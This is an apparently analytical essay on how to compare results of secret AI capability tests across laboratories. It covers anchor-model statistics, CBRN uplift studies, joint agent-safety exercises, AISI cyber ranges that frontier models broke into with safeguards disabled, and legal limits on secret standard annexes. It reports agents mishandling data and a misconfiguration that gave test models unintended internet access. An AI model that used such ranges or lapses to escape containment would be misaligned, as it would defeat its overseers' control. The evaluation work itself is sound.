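Suppose laboratory 1 gives model A one secret test and laboratory 2 gives model B another. A regulator wants to know how much the models differ, but model A's score also rises relative to model B's if laboratory 1 has easier items, allows more attempts or happens to draw items that suit model A. Adding items reduces the effect of the chance draw, but not the effects of easier items or extra attempts. If test 2 is 10 points harder than test 1, the measured gap will still be off by about 10 points with 10,000 items on each test.

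In this invented example, two tests have 100 secret items each. Model A scores 62% on test 1 and model B scores 55% on test 2. The standard error of the 7-point gap is √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100), or about 0.07, so the 95% margin is about 14 points. That margin accounts only for sampling noise, not for any difference in difficulty between the tests.

Both laboratories then run an anchor model, one fixed AI model that several testers use to estimate how their tests differ:

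| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models A and B | 62 | 55 | 7 | 14 |
| Anchor model | 50 | 40 | 10 | 14 |
| Lead over the anchor | 12 | 15 | −3 | 19 |

The anchor model took both tests and scored 10 points lower on test 2. Because the model was the same, the drop must come from the tests, the elicitation or noise. Model A beat the anchor by 12 points on test 1, and model B beat it by 15 on test 2. A's raw score was 7 points higher than B's, but adjusting for the apparent 10-point advantage of taking test 1 puts B 3 points ahead.

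The margin grows because it now includes the uncertainty in the anchor's two scores, which the raw comparison ignored. If the errors in all four scores are independent, their variances add, and the standard error becomes √(0.00236 + 0.00248 + 0.00250 + 0.00240), or about 0.099. The margin is 1.96 times that, about 19 points. The adjusted gap could therefore be between −22 and 16 points, so the laboratories haven't shown which model is stronger.

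The 19-point margin is too wide because it treats the errors as independent. Model A and the anchor answer the same 100 items, so an unusually easy batch raises both scores, and much of that error cancels when the scores are compared. If the errors of two models on the same test have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to about 14 points. Each laboratory can calculate this correlation from its own records without showing anyone the items.

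Using five anchors would also cut the margin to about 15 points, even with independent errors. Quadrupling the number of items in each test would halve the original margin to about 10 points. But confirming a 3-point gap by adding items would take more than 4,000 per test, and few laboratories could pay experts to write that many.

Several anchors also show whether the tests measure the same ability. If five anchors drop by 3, 7, 10, 13 and 17 points between test 1 and test 2, noise could explain the spread, and 10 points is a reasonable adjustment. If one anchor instead rises by 15 points, one stays the same, and the other three drop by 10, 20 and 35, the average drop is still 10, but the tests probably measure different skills, in which case no single adjustment would be fair to every model.

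An anchor works best if it scores in the middle of the range on both tests. Percentage points are misleading near the ends of the scale. On the log-odds scale that NIST uses, the step from 90% to 95% is nearly four times as large as the step from 50% to 55%. A score of 0% or 100% shows only that the test is very hard or very easy for the anchor.

The anchor also has to stay the same for years. A model with downloadable weights is the most reliable choice, since a developer may change or retire a model it hosts. But publishing such a model's score on a pathogen test would show attackers how much pathogen knowledge a free model contains. The laboratories could exchange the anchor's scores privately and publish only the 10-point difference.

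### Studies that measure different things

The example assumed that both laboratories wanted to measure the same ability. Uplift studies often don't. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, found that such studies differ in whom they count as a non-expert, which threats they cover, what they compare the model with, how they score the results and when they call an effect important. The researchers, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, list earlier work that includes biological studies by RAND, OpenAI, Anthropic, Arora and colleagues, and Hong and colleagues:

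| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | No significant difference in the quality of plans |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | At most mild uplift, not significant after correction |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 people per group | 2.53 times the control group's result with Claude Opus 4 |
| Arora and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices, on computer tasks | 4.16 times the accuracy |
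| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices, in a laboratory | No significant effect on the main outcome |

The last two studies gave novices AI models of about the same generation. Both results may be right, because answering questions at a computer is different from working at a bench. Publishing every item from both studies would help readers understand the difference, but the studies would still have measured different things.

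Gupta and colleagues then ran their own study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear planning. They invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 non-experts. One group wrote a plan with only the internet and revised it the next day with an AI model. A second group had only the internet, and a third had the model from the start. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

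The team judged the same model by several criteria and got different answers:

| Criterion | Fields in which the model met it |
|---|---|
| Experts rated at least 10% of the sampled instruction as expert-level | All four |
| Significant and sizeable improvement over the internet alone, for both new and revised plans | Radiological only |
| Experts' estimates of success exceeded cut-offs that the team drew from past incidents | Radiological; chemical on one of two measures |

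Given the same data, a developer that used only the first criterion would report a problem in four fields, and one that used only the second would report a problem in one. A shared decision rule would remove that disagreement.

After this test, the developer changed the model's training and its content filter, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Gupta and colleagues describe the model only as a pre-release frontier model, so another laboratory can't test the same model to check the results. *STREAM*'s reporting rules would at least require the model's version.

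*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls the field "methodologically immature" and says testers often do not explain clearly how they ran an assessment.

### What government testers had to agree on

Government institutes have tried running tests together. In early 2025, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science held its second joint exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

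The third exercise tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led a cyber strand (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). The first strand had 158 tasks, mostly from public datasets. Participants translated them from English into eight other languages and ran them on two models. Two more AI models and human annotators then judged whether each agent had behaved safely.

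The participants had access to the test items, but they had to settle many details that affect a score. In some of the original datasets, a language model simulated the agent's tools, so the same action could produce a different response each time. The team wrote fixed tools instead. It also reworded tasks that asked for advice, so that "write instructions to do x" became "do x". On a malicious task, an agent failed whether it did all of the harm or only part of it.

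A score can also depend on how a laboratory counts tasks spoiled by technical faults. The exercise's pass rate divides the number of passes by all tasks, but its measure of disagreement between human and AI judges leaves out tasks that the humans couldn't assess. Suppose an agent passes 63 of 100 tasks and faults spoil another 10. Its pass rate is 63% if the laboratory counts every task, and 70% if it counts only the 90 it could assess. That 7-point difference is as large as the gap between models A and B.

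The cyber strand separately analysed prompt wording and bugs in the virtual machines. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran these tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* summarises a smaller exercise on 12 everyday tasks, in which the Singaporean and Korean institutes found that agents could finish a task and still mishandle data. One laboratory might give such an agent full marks for finishing the task, while another might fail it for mishandling the data.

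The Network said test results were not its main interest and labelled the models A to D instead of naming them. Its exercises therefore don't establish how closely national institutes agree on how dangerous a particular model is. They are better evidence that institutes need to share more than the test items to compare results.

### One organisation runs the hidden test

Results are much easier to compare if one organisation keeps a hidden test and runs it on every developer's model. The difficulty is then the same for every model, and so is the elicitation if the organisation uses the same settings. If models A and B had scored 62% and 55% on the same 100 items, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the margin of error on the gap would be about 10 points instead of 14.

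SecureBio does this for biology. It tests models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, before release, and keeps some tasks that it shares with nobody outside the organisation. To detect contamination, it regularly compares models' scores on these tasks with their scores on the others. When it runs its private tests for developers, it withholds the solutions and reports only summary scores, so that developers can't work on particular tasks. Developers may not train on any part of a test. The 9-point gap between o1 and o3 comes from SecureBio's own run of its Virology Capabilities Test.

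Developers don't always give testers the same access to their models. SecureBio asks for versions without safety filters or safety training and discloses which configurations it received. If one developer supplies such a version and another doesn't, their scores are hard to compare even with that disclosure. SecureBio also discloses funding. Developers may ask it to redact confidential business information but not unfavourable findings.

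Relying on one organisation means its mistakes affect every result. If 12 of the 100 answers in the scoring guide are wrong, a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly will score about 70. A weaker model will lose points too, so the ranking will probably stay the same. But the stronger model would wrongly fall below a threshold of 75.

AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons, measures how often chatbots give unsafe answers. Version 1.0, from December 2024, covered 12 types of hazard, including indiscriminate weapons. It had 12,000 practice prompts and another 12,000 that MLCommons kept hidden for official results. AI evaluators mark the answers, and most grades depend on how a system compares with reference models, which provide a fixed point of comparison.

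Those reference models can help keep results comparable when the hidden prompts change. Suppose the reference gives unsafe answers to 2% of prompts and a new chatbot to 1%. If MLCommons switched to a harder set of prompts that doubled both rates, the chatbot would still give unsafe answers half as often as the reference. But AILuminate measures safe behaviour rather than capability, so a chatbot that can't give useful answers about weapons could get the same grade as one that can but always refuses.

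The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps some tests hidden, including cyber tests, and had studied more than 30 advanced systems within about two years of its founding in 2023. In The Last Ones, a simulated company network, an attack takes 32 steps. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. AISI also charts progress against the amount of text each model processed, so readers can compare models at equal amounts.

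Anchor models are still useful to a single organisation when it changes its test. AISI ran seven models on both an old and a new simulated network, with 122 runs in total. Without such an overlap, a rise in scores from one year to the next might mean only that the new test was easier.

If a single organisation ran all the tests, it would need access to every developer's models, which some companies and governments won't allow. A Chinese developer might not give a British institute access to an unreleased model, and an American developer might not give a Chinese institute access. The most realistic arrangement is for a few organisations to keep their own hidden tests and run them on a shared set of downloadable models, so that their results can be compared.

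### Exchanging staff or software

An anchor's 10-point drop doesn't reveal whether test 2 has harder items or laboratory 2 is worse at drawing out a model's abilities. An exchange of security-cleared staff could separate the two. Each laboratory's team would run the anchor on both tests, with its own prompts and tools:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1's team | 50 | 44 |
| Laboratory 2's team | 46 | 40 |

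In this invented example, the anchor scores 6 points lower on test 2 than on test 1, whichever team runs it. On either test, laboratory 1's team gets 4 points more from the anchor than laboratory 2's team. So 6 of the 10 points come from difficulty and 4 from elicitation. Laboratory 2 could make up the 4 points by adopting better methods. In practice, each team would need several runs and a few hundred items, because differences this small could easily be noise.

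Visiting staff could also read the unpublished items, which NTI's working group doesn't allow, and judge whether both tests cover the same skill. Smartcard laboratories learn from confidential example ratings in a similar way. Such exchanges are most realistic between allies such as the United Kingdom and the United States, whose institutes already run some tests together, according to NIST.

Laboratories that can't exchange staff could exchange software. Laboratory 2 would send its prompts and tools to laboratory 1, whose staff would run them on test 1 and return only the total score. Neither laboratory would see the other's test items, though laboratories might object to sharing their best elicitation methods.

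Testers are also sometimes wrong about their own test conditions. OpenAI describes two sets of cyber tests in which its models had internet access. AISI allowed it deliberately, so that the models could find tools as a real attacker would. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, meant to block it, but a misconfiguration let the models reach the public internet. Until someone noticed, Irregular could have reported its test conditions fully and honestly and still been wrong about them.

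### Secret tests of airport scanners

European governments already accept each other's results from a restricted test of airport explosives detectors. They belong to the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), which has 44 member states. According to slides on the website of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, national test centres used to have different methods. This was costly for manufacturers, and countries without a test centre had trouble approving equipment. In August 2009 ECAC launched its Common Evaluation Process, with a shared method and a common list of threats.

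ECAC (2025) sets out who receives what in its answers to frequently asked questions:

| Who | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers | A summary of the method; a spoken debriefing; a letter that says whether the machine passed |
| National authorities in all 44 states | The results and two levels of test report for machines that pass |
| European Commission | The same reports |
| Public | A list of the configurations that passed |

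The performance requirements are confidential, and manufacturers have to ask their national authority for them. The debriefing uses code names for the explosives, and the manufacturer gets only the final letter in writing. The debriefing still helps an honest manufacturer, who may learn, for example, the detection rate for each category of threat.

All 44 states recognise the results, but ECAC doesn't certify machines, and each state decides for itself whether to approve one. Under EU law, a machine that passes automatically becomes eligible for the "EU Stamp", a common mark of approval, and has a pending status until the final decision. States outside ECAC may also use the public lists. According to ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment*, the US Transportation Security Administration joined as an associate in June 2025, after signing a memorandum.

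Seven test centres, one of them American, took part in ECAC's Common Evaluation Process in October 2025, and a Swiss centre joined their meeting in March 2026. A management group assigns each machine to a centre by rotation, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to pick a lenient one. Members of the group then have at least 15 days to read the draft report. The report needs at least six endorsements, three of them from countries whose centres do the testing. ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process of security equipment developments* (2022) also describes a quality plan for the centres and standard software for writing reports.

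AI testers could copy much of this, especially the rotation and the reading of reports by rival laboratories. They could also copy the simple public verdict. ECAC's list shows which scanners met the standard, not how their detection rates compare, so small differences between test centres matter only for machines close to the pass mark. Similarly, two AI laboratories with a 19-point margin can't rank models that are 3 points apart, but they could agree that a model 40 points above the threshold has crossed it.

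If a manufacturer changes only the detection software, the process also lets a centre run the new version on scans saved from the full test. An AI laboratory could likewise run a new safety filter on saved conversations. It couldn't test a new model that way, because the new model would produce different conversations.

Scanners are easier to compare than AI models in other respects. A centre can place a known quantity of explosive in a bag, and the machine's ability to find it doesn't depend on how well someone writes a prompt. ECAC's results have no expiry date, although a machine leaves the current list when its standard becomes obsolete. An AI model that failed a test in January, by contrast, might pass in June with new tools. But outsiders largely have to trust that the centres are consistent, because ECAC's public answers don't include a figure for how often two centres agree about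 the same machine.

### The Zero Energy result

AISI's detailed announcement about its most difficult cyber test, Zero Energy, shows how much outsiders can learn about a hidden test. Zero Energy is a simulated company network in which AISI planted no route for an attacker, unlike in earlier tests. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what the public versions would do.

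*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run.

A reader can calculate that if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were 78%, it would have only a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so the true rate is probably higher. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so in NIST's terms they are strong evidence of benchmark accuracy and much weaker evidence of generalised accuracy. Answering one yeast item correctly 12 times would have the same limitation.

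According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. Outsiders could not have found this error and know about it only because AISI disclosed it. The security firm SpecterOps had helped to build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed its design, but a design review won't necessarily catch a mistake in the set-up.

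If all three models had the same head start, it doesn't explain why two succeeded and one failed, but it does make the network easier than AISI intended. Only AISI can measure by how much. AISI also can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. These three models wouldn't help much as anchors for that comparison, because one failed every time and the other two always succeeded. A model that broke in on about half its runs would be more informative.

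Irregular tested two of the same models, which allows a rough comparison between testers. The figures for its tests come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. CyScenarioBench tests long attacks, and FrontierCyber tests the search for unknown flaws in real products:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, Zero Energy | 0% | 100% |
| Irregular, CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Irregular, FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
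| Irregular, FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Irregular, FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Irregular, FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |

Both testers found GPT-6 Astra stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, and their agreement is valuable because they used different hidden tests. But the gap between the two models ranges from zero to 100 points, depending on the test. A reader who saw only AISI's result might think GPT-5.6 Sol had little ability to attack networks, while one who saw only the elite challenges might think the models were equal. GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the testers' difficulty labels are a poor guide to how hard a task will be for a model.

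Outsiders also can't reconcile two of Irregular's results. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 of Irregular's shorter "Atomic" challenges at least once. In the later report, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22, yet Irregular rates it as stronger than Sol on all three groups of tests. Irregular may have replaced some challenges, allowed fewer attempts or relied on average success rates. It could clear this up without revealing any challenges by stating how many of the 22 were the same and how many attempts each model had.

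AISI intends to test other developers' models on Zero Energy. The next version will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. Its success rates won't be directly comparable with the December result unless AISI also runs at least one of the original models on the new version.

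## Whether an open standards body can keep part of a standard secret

SC 42's rules entitle every member country to read a draft and object to it, so the committee couldn't revise a test while showing the plans only to people it trusts, as AISI can with Zero Energy. A committee that wants a restricted annex has to satisfy those rules or find a way around them. Further rules apply once a government gives a standard legal force, and export controls limit which foreigners may read an unpublished annex.

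### What the openness rules require

The broadest rules come from the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges governments to use international standards as a basis for regulation. Wijkström and McDaniels (2013) point out in *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* that governments keep some flexibility over which standard they choose and how they use it. In 2000 the WTO committee in charge of the agreement adopted six principles for developing international standards: transparency; openness; impartiality and consensus; effectiveness and relevance; coherence; and attention to developing countries.

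The difficulty comes from transparency, which includes "the prompt publication of a standard upon adoption", and openness, which means that membership is "open on a non-discriminatory basis" to bodies from at least all WTO members. A standards body can charge for the text, but giving it only to approved readers hardly counts as publication.

The WTO has applied the openness principle in a dispute over US "dolphin-safe" tuna labels. Mexico argued that the United States should have based its labels on a definition from an international dolphin conservation agreement. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body decided that the group behind the definition was not an international standardising body, because a new country could join only if the existing parties agreed to invite it. A closed group of states that wrote a biological annex would probably not qualify either, for the same reason.

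Governments could still use such a group's standard, but they would lose the presumption that a regulation based on an international standard is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A country whose AI models failed the test could then challenge the regulation more easily. The agreement covers only goods, though, and it is unsettled whether an AI model that customers use over the internet counts as one. The agreement also lets governments withhold information to protect their essential security interests, but this exception does not extend to standards bodies.

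ISO and IEC have built the six principles into their own procedures. Under their Directives, "All National Bodies have the right to participate in the work of committees" (ISO/IEC, 2026). ISO's members include the standards bodies of Russia, Iran and North Korea.

If SC 42 treated an annex like any other text, a small group could write it in relative privacy. The group would need experts from at least five participating countries, or fewer if the management board agreed that only a few countries had the knowledge. Any other participating country could still nominate an expert. The chair could skip the round of comments within the committee, but at the enquiry stage the draft would go to every national body, even those that never joined the committee.

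If 100 national bodies each gave the draft to ten people, and each reader had a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year, as assumed earlier, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 63%. The committee must also circulate a report that reproduces the comments in full, so an expert who quoted a test item to criticise it would spread the item further.

The committee could instead send out only the public text and ask members to approve an annex they hadn't read. If 36 participating members and 24 other bodies voted, 13 negative votes from participating members would be enough to block approval, as would 16 from bodies of any kind. But a negative vote counts only if it comes with technical comments, and a country that hasn't seen the annex would struggle to write any. The chair might disregard its vote, and the dispute could go to the management board.

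Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, which covers drafting, requires any document from outside ISO and IEC that is cited as a normative reference to be "publicly available". A standard therefore cannot use such a reference to cite a secret outside document instead of attaching it. The US Department of Defense could refer to the classified MIL-STD-2169 because its own standard was never a consensus standard. ISO and IEC wrote these rules and could change them, but the countries that expect to be refused access would have a say.

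The frontier AI risk framework that INCITS is drafting has to follow American rules. The Essential Requirements of ANSI (2025) open participation to all who are "directly and materially interested", and a committee may not unreasonably restrict voting membership on the basis of technical qualifications. Drafts go out for public comment, as does any later change of substance, and the finished standard has to appear within six months of approval. Three other provisions bear directly on an annex:

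- Any part of the document that did not go through the consensus process "shall not contain requirements necessary for conformance".
- The standard can't require a proprietary product, defined as one that "cannot be obtained or recreated without the consent of the owner". A secret set of test items fits that description almost exactly.
- The standard can't dictate a particular testing facility, so it couldn't oblige everyone to use one host.

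The Essential Requirements also apply to government agencies. NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025) make them the "final controlling document" when its Information Technology Laboratory develops an American National Standard.

### A standard that needs nothing from the annex

A committee can avoid most of these problems by putting every requirement in the public text. For the yeast test, the standard could require 100 items, agreement between two specialists on each answer, and a score between 45 and 55 from a specified anchor model. A host could keep its own set of items secret, and a laboratory without access to it could write another that meets the same requirements. Since laboratories could comply without the host's set, that set would not be part of the standard.

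ANSI lets a standard name known sources of a product or service in a footnote, provided they make it reasonably available and the footnote adds the words "or the equivalent". For health or safety reasons, a standard may also require independent testing in general terms, without naming the tester. The anchor would probably have to be a freely downloadable model, because requiring a proprietary one would break the same rule that makes the secret set a problem.

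Under this solution, laboratories would not all use the same test items, so they would have to compare results through anchor models. The standard would then reveal roughly how a free model scores on a pathogen test.

Laboratories already take hidden tests under an open standard. In proficiency testing, a provider sends many laboratories the same sample, such as water containing a known amount of lead, and compares their answers with a value it has kept secret. ISO/IEC 17043 sets public requirements for these providers but doesn't contain the values. An AI standard could specify how the holder of a secret test must store it, revise it, vet the people who read it and hear appeals. But a proficiency test's values need to stay secret only until the round of testing closes. A biological test would have to stay secret for longer, so its holder would need far stricter rules.

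### When a standard becomes part of EU law

The European Commission can ask standards bodies to write a harmonised standard to support an EU law. If a manufacturer follows the standard, authorities assume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

In 2018 two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards that supported EU laws on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2024). On 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P, the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people must be able to read the law to know whether a product complies. It therefore found an overriding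 public interest in disclosure. The Court did not decide whether the standards deserved copyright protection.

The case concerned only four documents, but according to LexisNexis' *CJEU* (2024), the Court's reasoning applies to other harmonised standards. Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money?* calls the decision a landmark. ISO and IEC, whose texts are the basis of many European standards, went to the General Court in late 2024 to challenge a Commission decision to release some of those standards.

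The AI Act allows a harmonised standard to replace the Code of Practice for the most capable general-purpose models. If the Commission requested such a standard with a restricted annex, someone could ask for the annex under the same access law. The Commission would have a better reason to refuse than it had in 2018, because the exception for public security applies even when there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, unlike the exception for commercial interests. The 2024 judgment therefore doesn't oblige the EU to release a scoring guide on a pathogen.

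A different case limits what a secret annex can do. In 2005 security staff at Vienna airport stopped a passenger, Gottfried Heinrich, because he had tennis rackets in his hand luggage. The list of banned articles was in an unpublished annex to an EU regulation. The Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that the annex had no binding force insofar as it was meant to impose obligations on individuals.

The EU now publishes the rules for passengers and sends the sensitive measures to national governments in a separate, unpublished decision. A restricted annex could probably work the same way. It could contain instructions for national authorities and authorised laboratories, which would have the full text, while the public part would set out everything an AI developer has to do. Restricting the annex would be much harder to defend if a developer could break the law by failing to meet a requirement it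 was not allowed to read.

### When a standard becomes part of US law

American agencies often give legal force to a standard by citing it in a regulation instead of reprinting it, a practice called incorporation by reference. Under the Freedom of Information Act, the cited material counts as published only if it is "reasonably available to the class of persons affected". The Office of the Federal Register, which approves each incorporation, declined in 2014 to require free online access, so agencies can still cite a standard that costs money.

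Controlled distribution might meet the wording of this rule. If a regulation bound only five AI developers, the agency could give each one a copy of the standard and argue that the whole affected class had it. However, an incorporated document is normally open to public inspection at the agency and the National Archives. Customers and rival companies could also claim to belong to the affected class. Copyright adds little protection, since a federal appeals court held in 2023 that posting incorporated standards online for non-commercial purposes was fair use.

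An agency could also leave the annex out of the regulation. Under the Act, people generally don't have to obey requirements that the government should have published but didn't, unless they had "actual and timely notice" of the terms. Properly classified material is exempt from the publication duty.

*Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006) shows how much secrecy American courts may allow a government in the rules it enforces. On 4 July 2002, John Gilmore tried to board domestic flights in California without showing identification, and two airlines turned him away. Staff told him that government rules required identification, but he couldn't read those rules because they were in a secret security directive. Gilmore argued that nobody can be bound by a secret law.

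The appeals court read the directive in private and ruled against him. It found that he had actual notice of what he had to do because airline staff had told him he could show identification or undergo a more thorough search. The court also stressed that he faced no criminal penalty, only the loss of his flight. The ruling therefore supports delaying a model's release under an unseen test more strongly than it supports fining or prosecuting the developer.

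Airlines, unlike passengers, receive the text of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) directives addressed to them. TSA rules require an airline to acknowledge receipt, explain how it will comply, and limit access to people with an operational need to know. The airline may object or propose alternative measures, but objecting doesn't postpone the deadline.

A government could regulate AI developers as the TSA regulates airlines, taking comments confidentially instead of holding a public consultation. The TSA's directives work because Congress gave the agency power to issue binding security rules and keep them from the public. Executive Order 14409, by contrast, set up only a voluntary framework. Airlines also share an interest in preventing attacks on their aircraft, whereas AI developers might use a test's text to train their models to pass it.

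### What export rules allow participants to share

An annex that is legal to share within a country may be illegal to send abroad. The US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover goods and also technology, which includes the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Explaining that information to a foreign colleague can count as an export, even at a meeting in the United States.

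The regulations treat the three ways of sharing a standard differently:

| How participants share unclassified information | Treatment under the regulations |
|---|---|
| In a standard that anyone can read or buy | Outside the regulations, because it counts as published |
| In committee work on a standard they intend to publish | Relief for some technology and software under the 2022 and 2024 rules |
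| In an annex for approved readers only | Ordinary controls, so the sender may need a licence |

The relief in the second row followed a problem with standards for 5G and other telecommunications. In May 2019 the department put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. Some American engineers then stopped contributing to committees that Huawei attended because they feared breaking the rules, while Huawei's engineers stayed. A 2020 rule let Americans share certain technology with Huawei for standards work.

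In September 2022 the department extended this relief to every organisation on the list and added software. The rule covered items under few or no other controls, and some encryption technology. Another rule widened the relief in July 2024 to keep export worries from discouraging American participation. Both were interim final rules, which take effect while the department is still collecting comments.

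The relief would probably not cover a restricted annex, because the department counts work as standards work only if the resulting standard is meant to be published. The 2022 rule also excluded more tightly controlled technology, such as know-how for producing dangerous pathogens, which is the kind of material the annex would protect.

Under the published-information rule, a company could post an unclassified scoring guide on its website without an export licence, yet need one to email the same guide in confidence to a laboratory in Beijing. Publishing the guide could still be unwise, and separate laws on classified information, Restricted Data and military technical data still apply. Americans are also barred from knowingly helping a weapons programme, even with public information.

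Licensing would be easier among allies. Exporters can send much controlled biological technology without a licence to members of the Australia Group, more than 40 governments that coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological materials. China and Russia are not members. To admit Chinese laboratories, a host would need a licence for most American contributions or would have to rely on contributors from elsewhere.

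### Who could hold the annex

An open committee can't easily hold the secret annex itself, so the realistic options are three outside bodies. Each could hold the annex while SC 42 or an American committee publishes the rest of the standard.

| Holder | Closest precedent | What the arrangement gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A government scheme | The EUCC, which relies on confidential smartcard material | Other countries' confidence, and most outsiders' say in the annex |
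| A closed consortium | GlobalPlatform's confidential expert group on attacks | Legal authority, and independence from the companies under test |
| A group of states | Mutual recognition of Common Criteria certificates | Rival states' participation, and the status of an international standard |

A government scheme can revise its annex without a ballot of national bodies and can penalise leaks. It can also require developers to take the test, if a law backs it. The public standard would keep its international status if it didn't depend on the annex. But standards experts would have little influence over the annex, which determines who passes, just as NIST has only a consulting role in the US cyber benchmarking process.

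A consortium could start soonest, because companies can sign non-disclosure agreements without waiting for legislation. Those agreements would also be its main protection against leaks, but a court can only award damages for a breach, not make the information secret again. The consortium would also risk breaching competition law, because rivals would be meeting in private to design a test that may decide whose product reaches the market. It could reduce that risk by admitting any company that meets published criteria and letting an outside host choose the test items. Like any other holder, it would still need export licences for some foreign members.

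States can share more with each other if they keep the group small. More than 30 countries recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates, but generally only at the lower levels of assurance. Members of a smaller European group, SOG-IS, recognised each other's certificates for the most demanding smartcard evaluations until the EU's certification scheme, the EUCC, largely took over. Members of such a group have to trust each other's laboratories and each other's ability to keep attack methods secret.

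The Australia Group works more loosely, without a treaty. Its members negotiate in confidence, decide by consensus and publish the resulting control lists, which each country enforces through its own law. A similar group for AI could publish which models had crossed a threshold and keep the test items secret. But any member could block a revision, and developers in China would have no reason to accept a test their government had not helped write.

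A group of states could try to recover international status by admitting every country that meets published security conditions. But in the tuna case, the Appellate Body looked at whether existing members could keep a newcomer out, and governments that share pathogen tests would insist on being able to do so.
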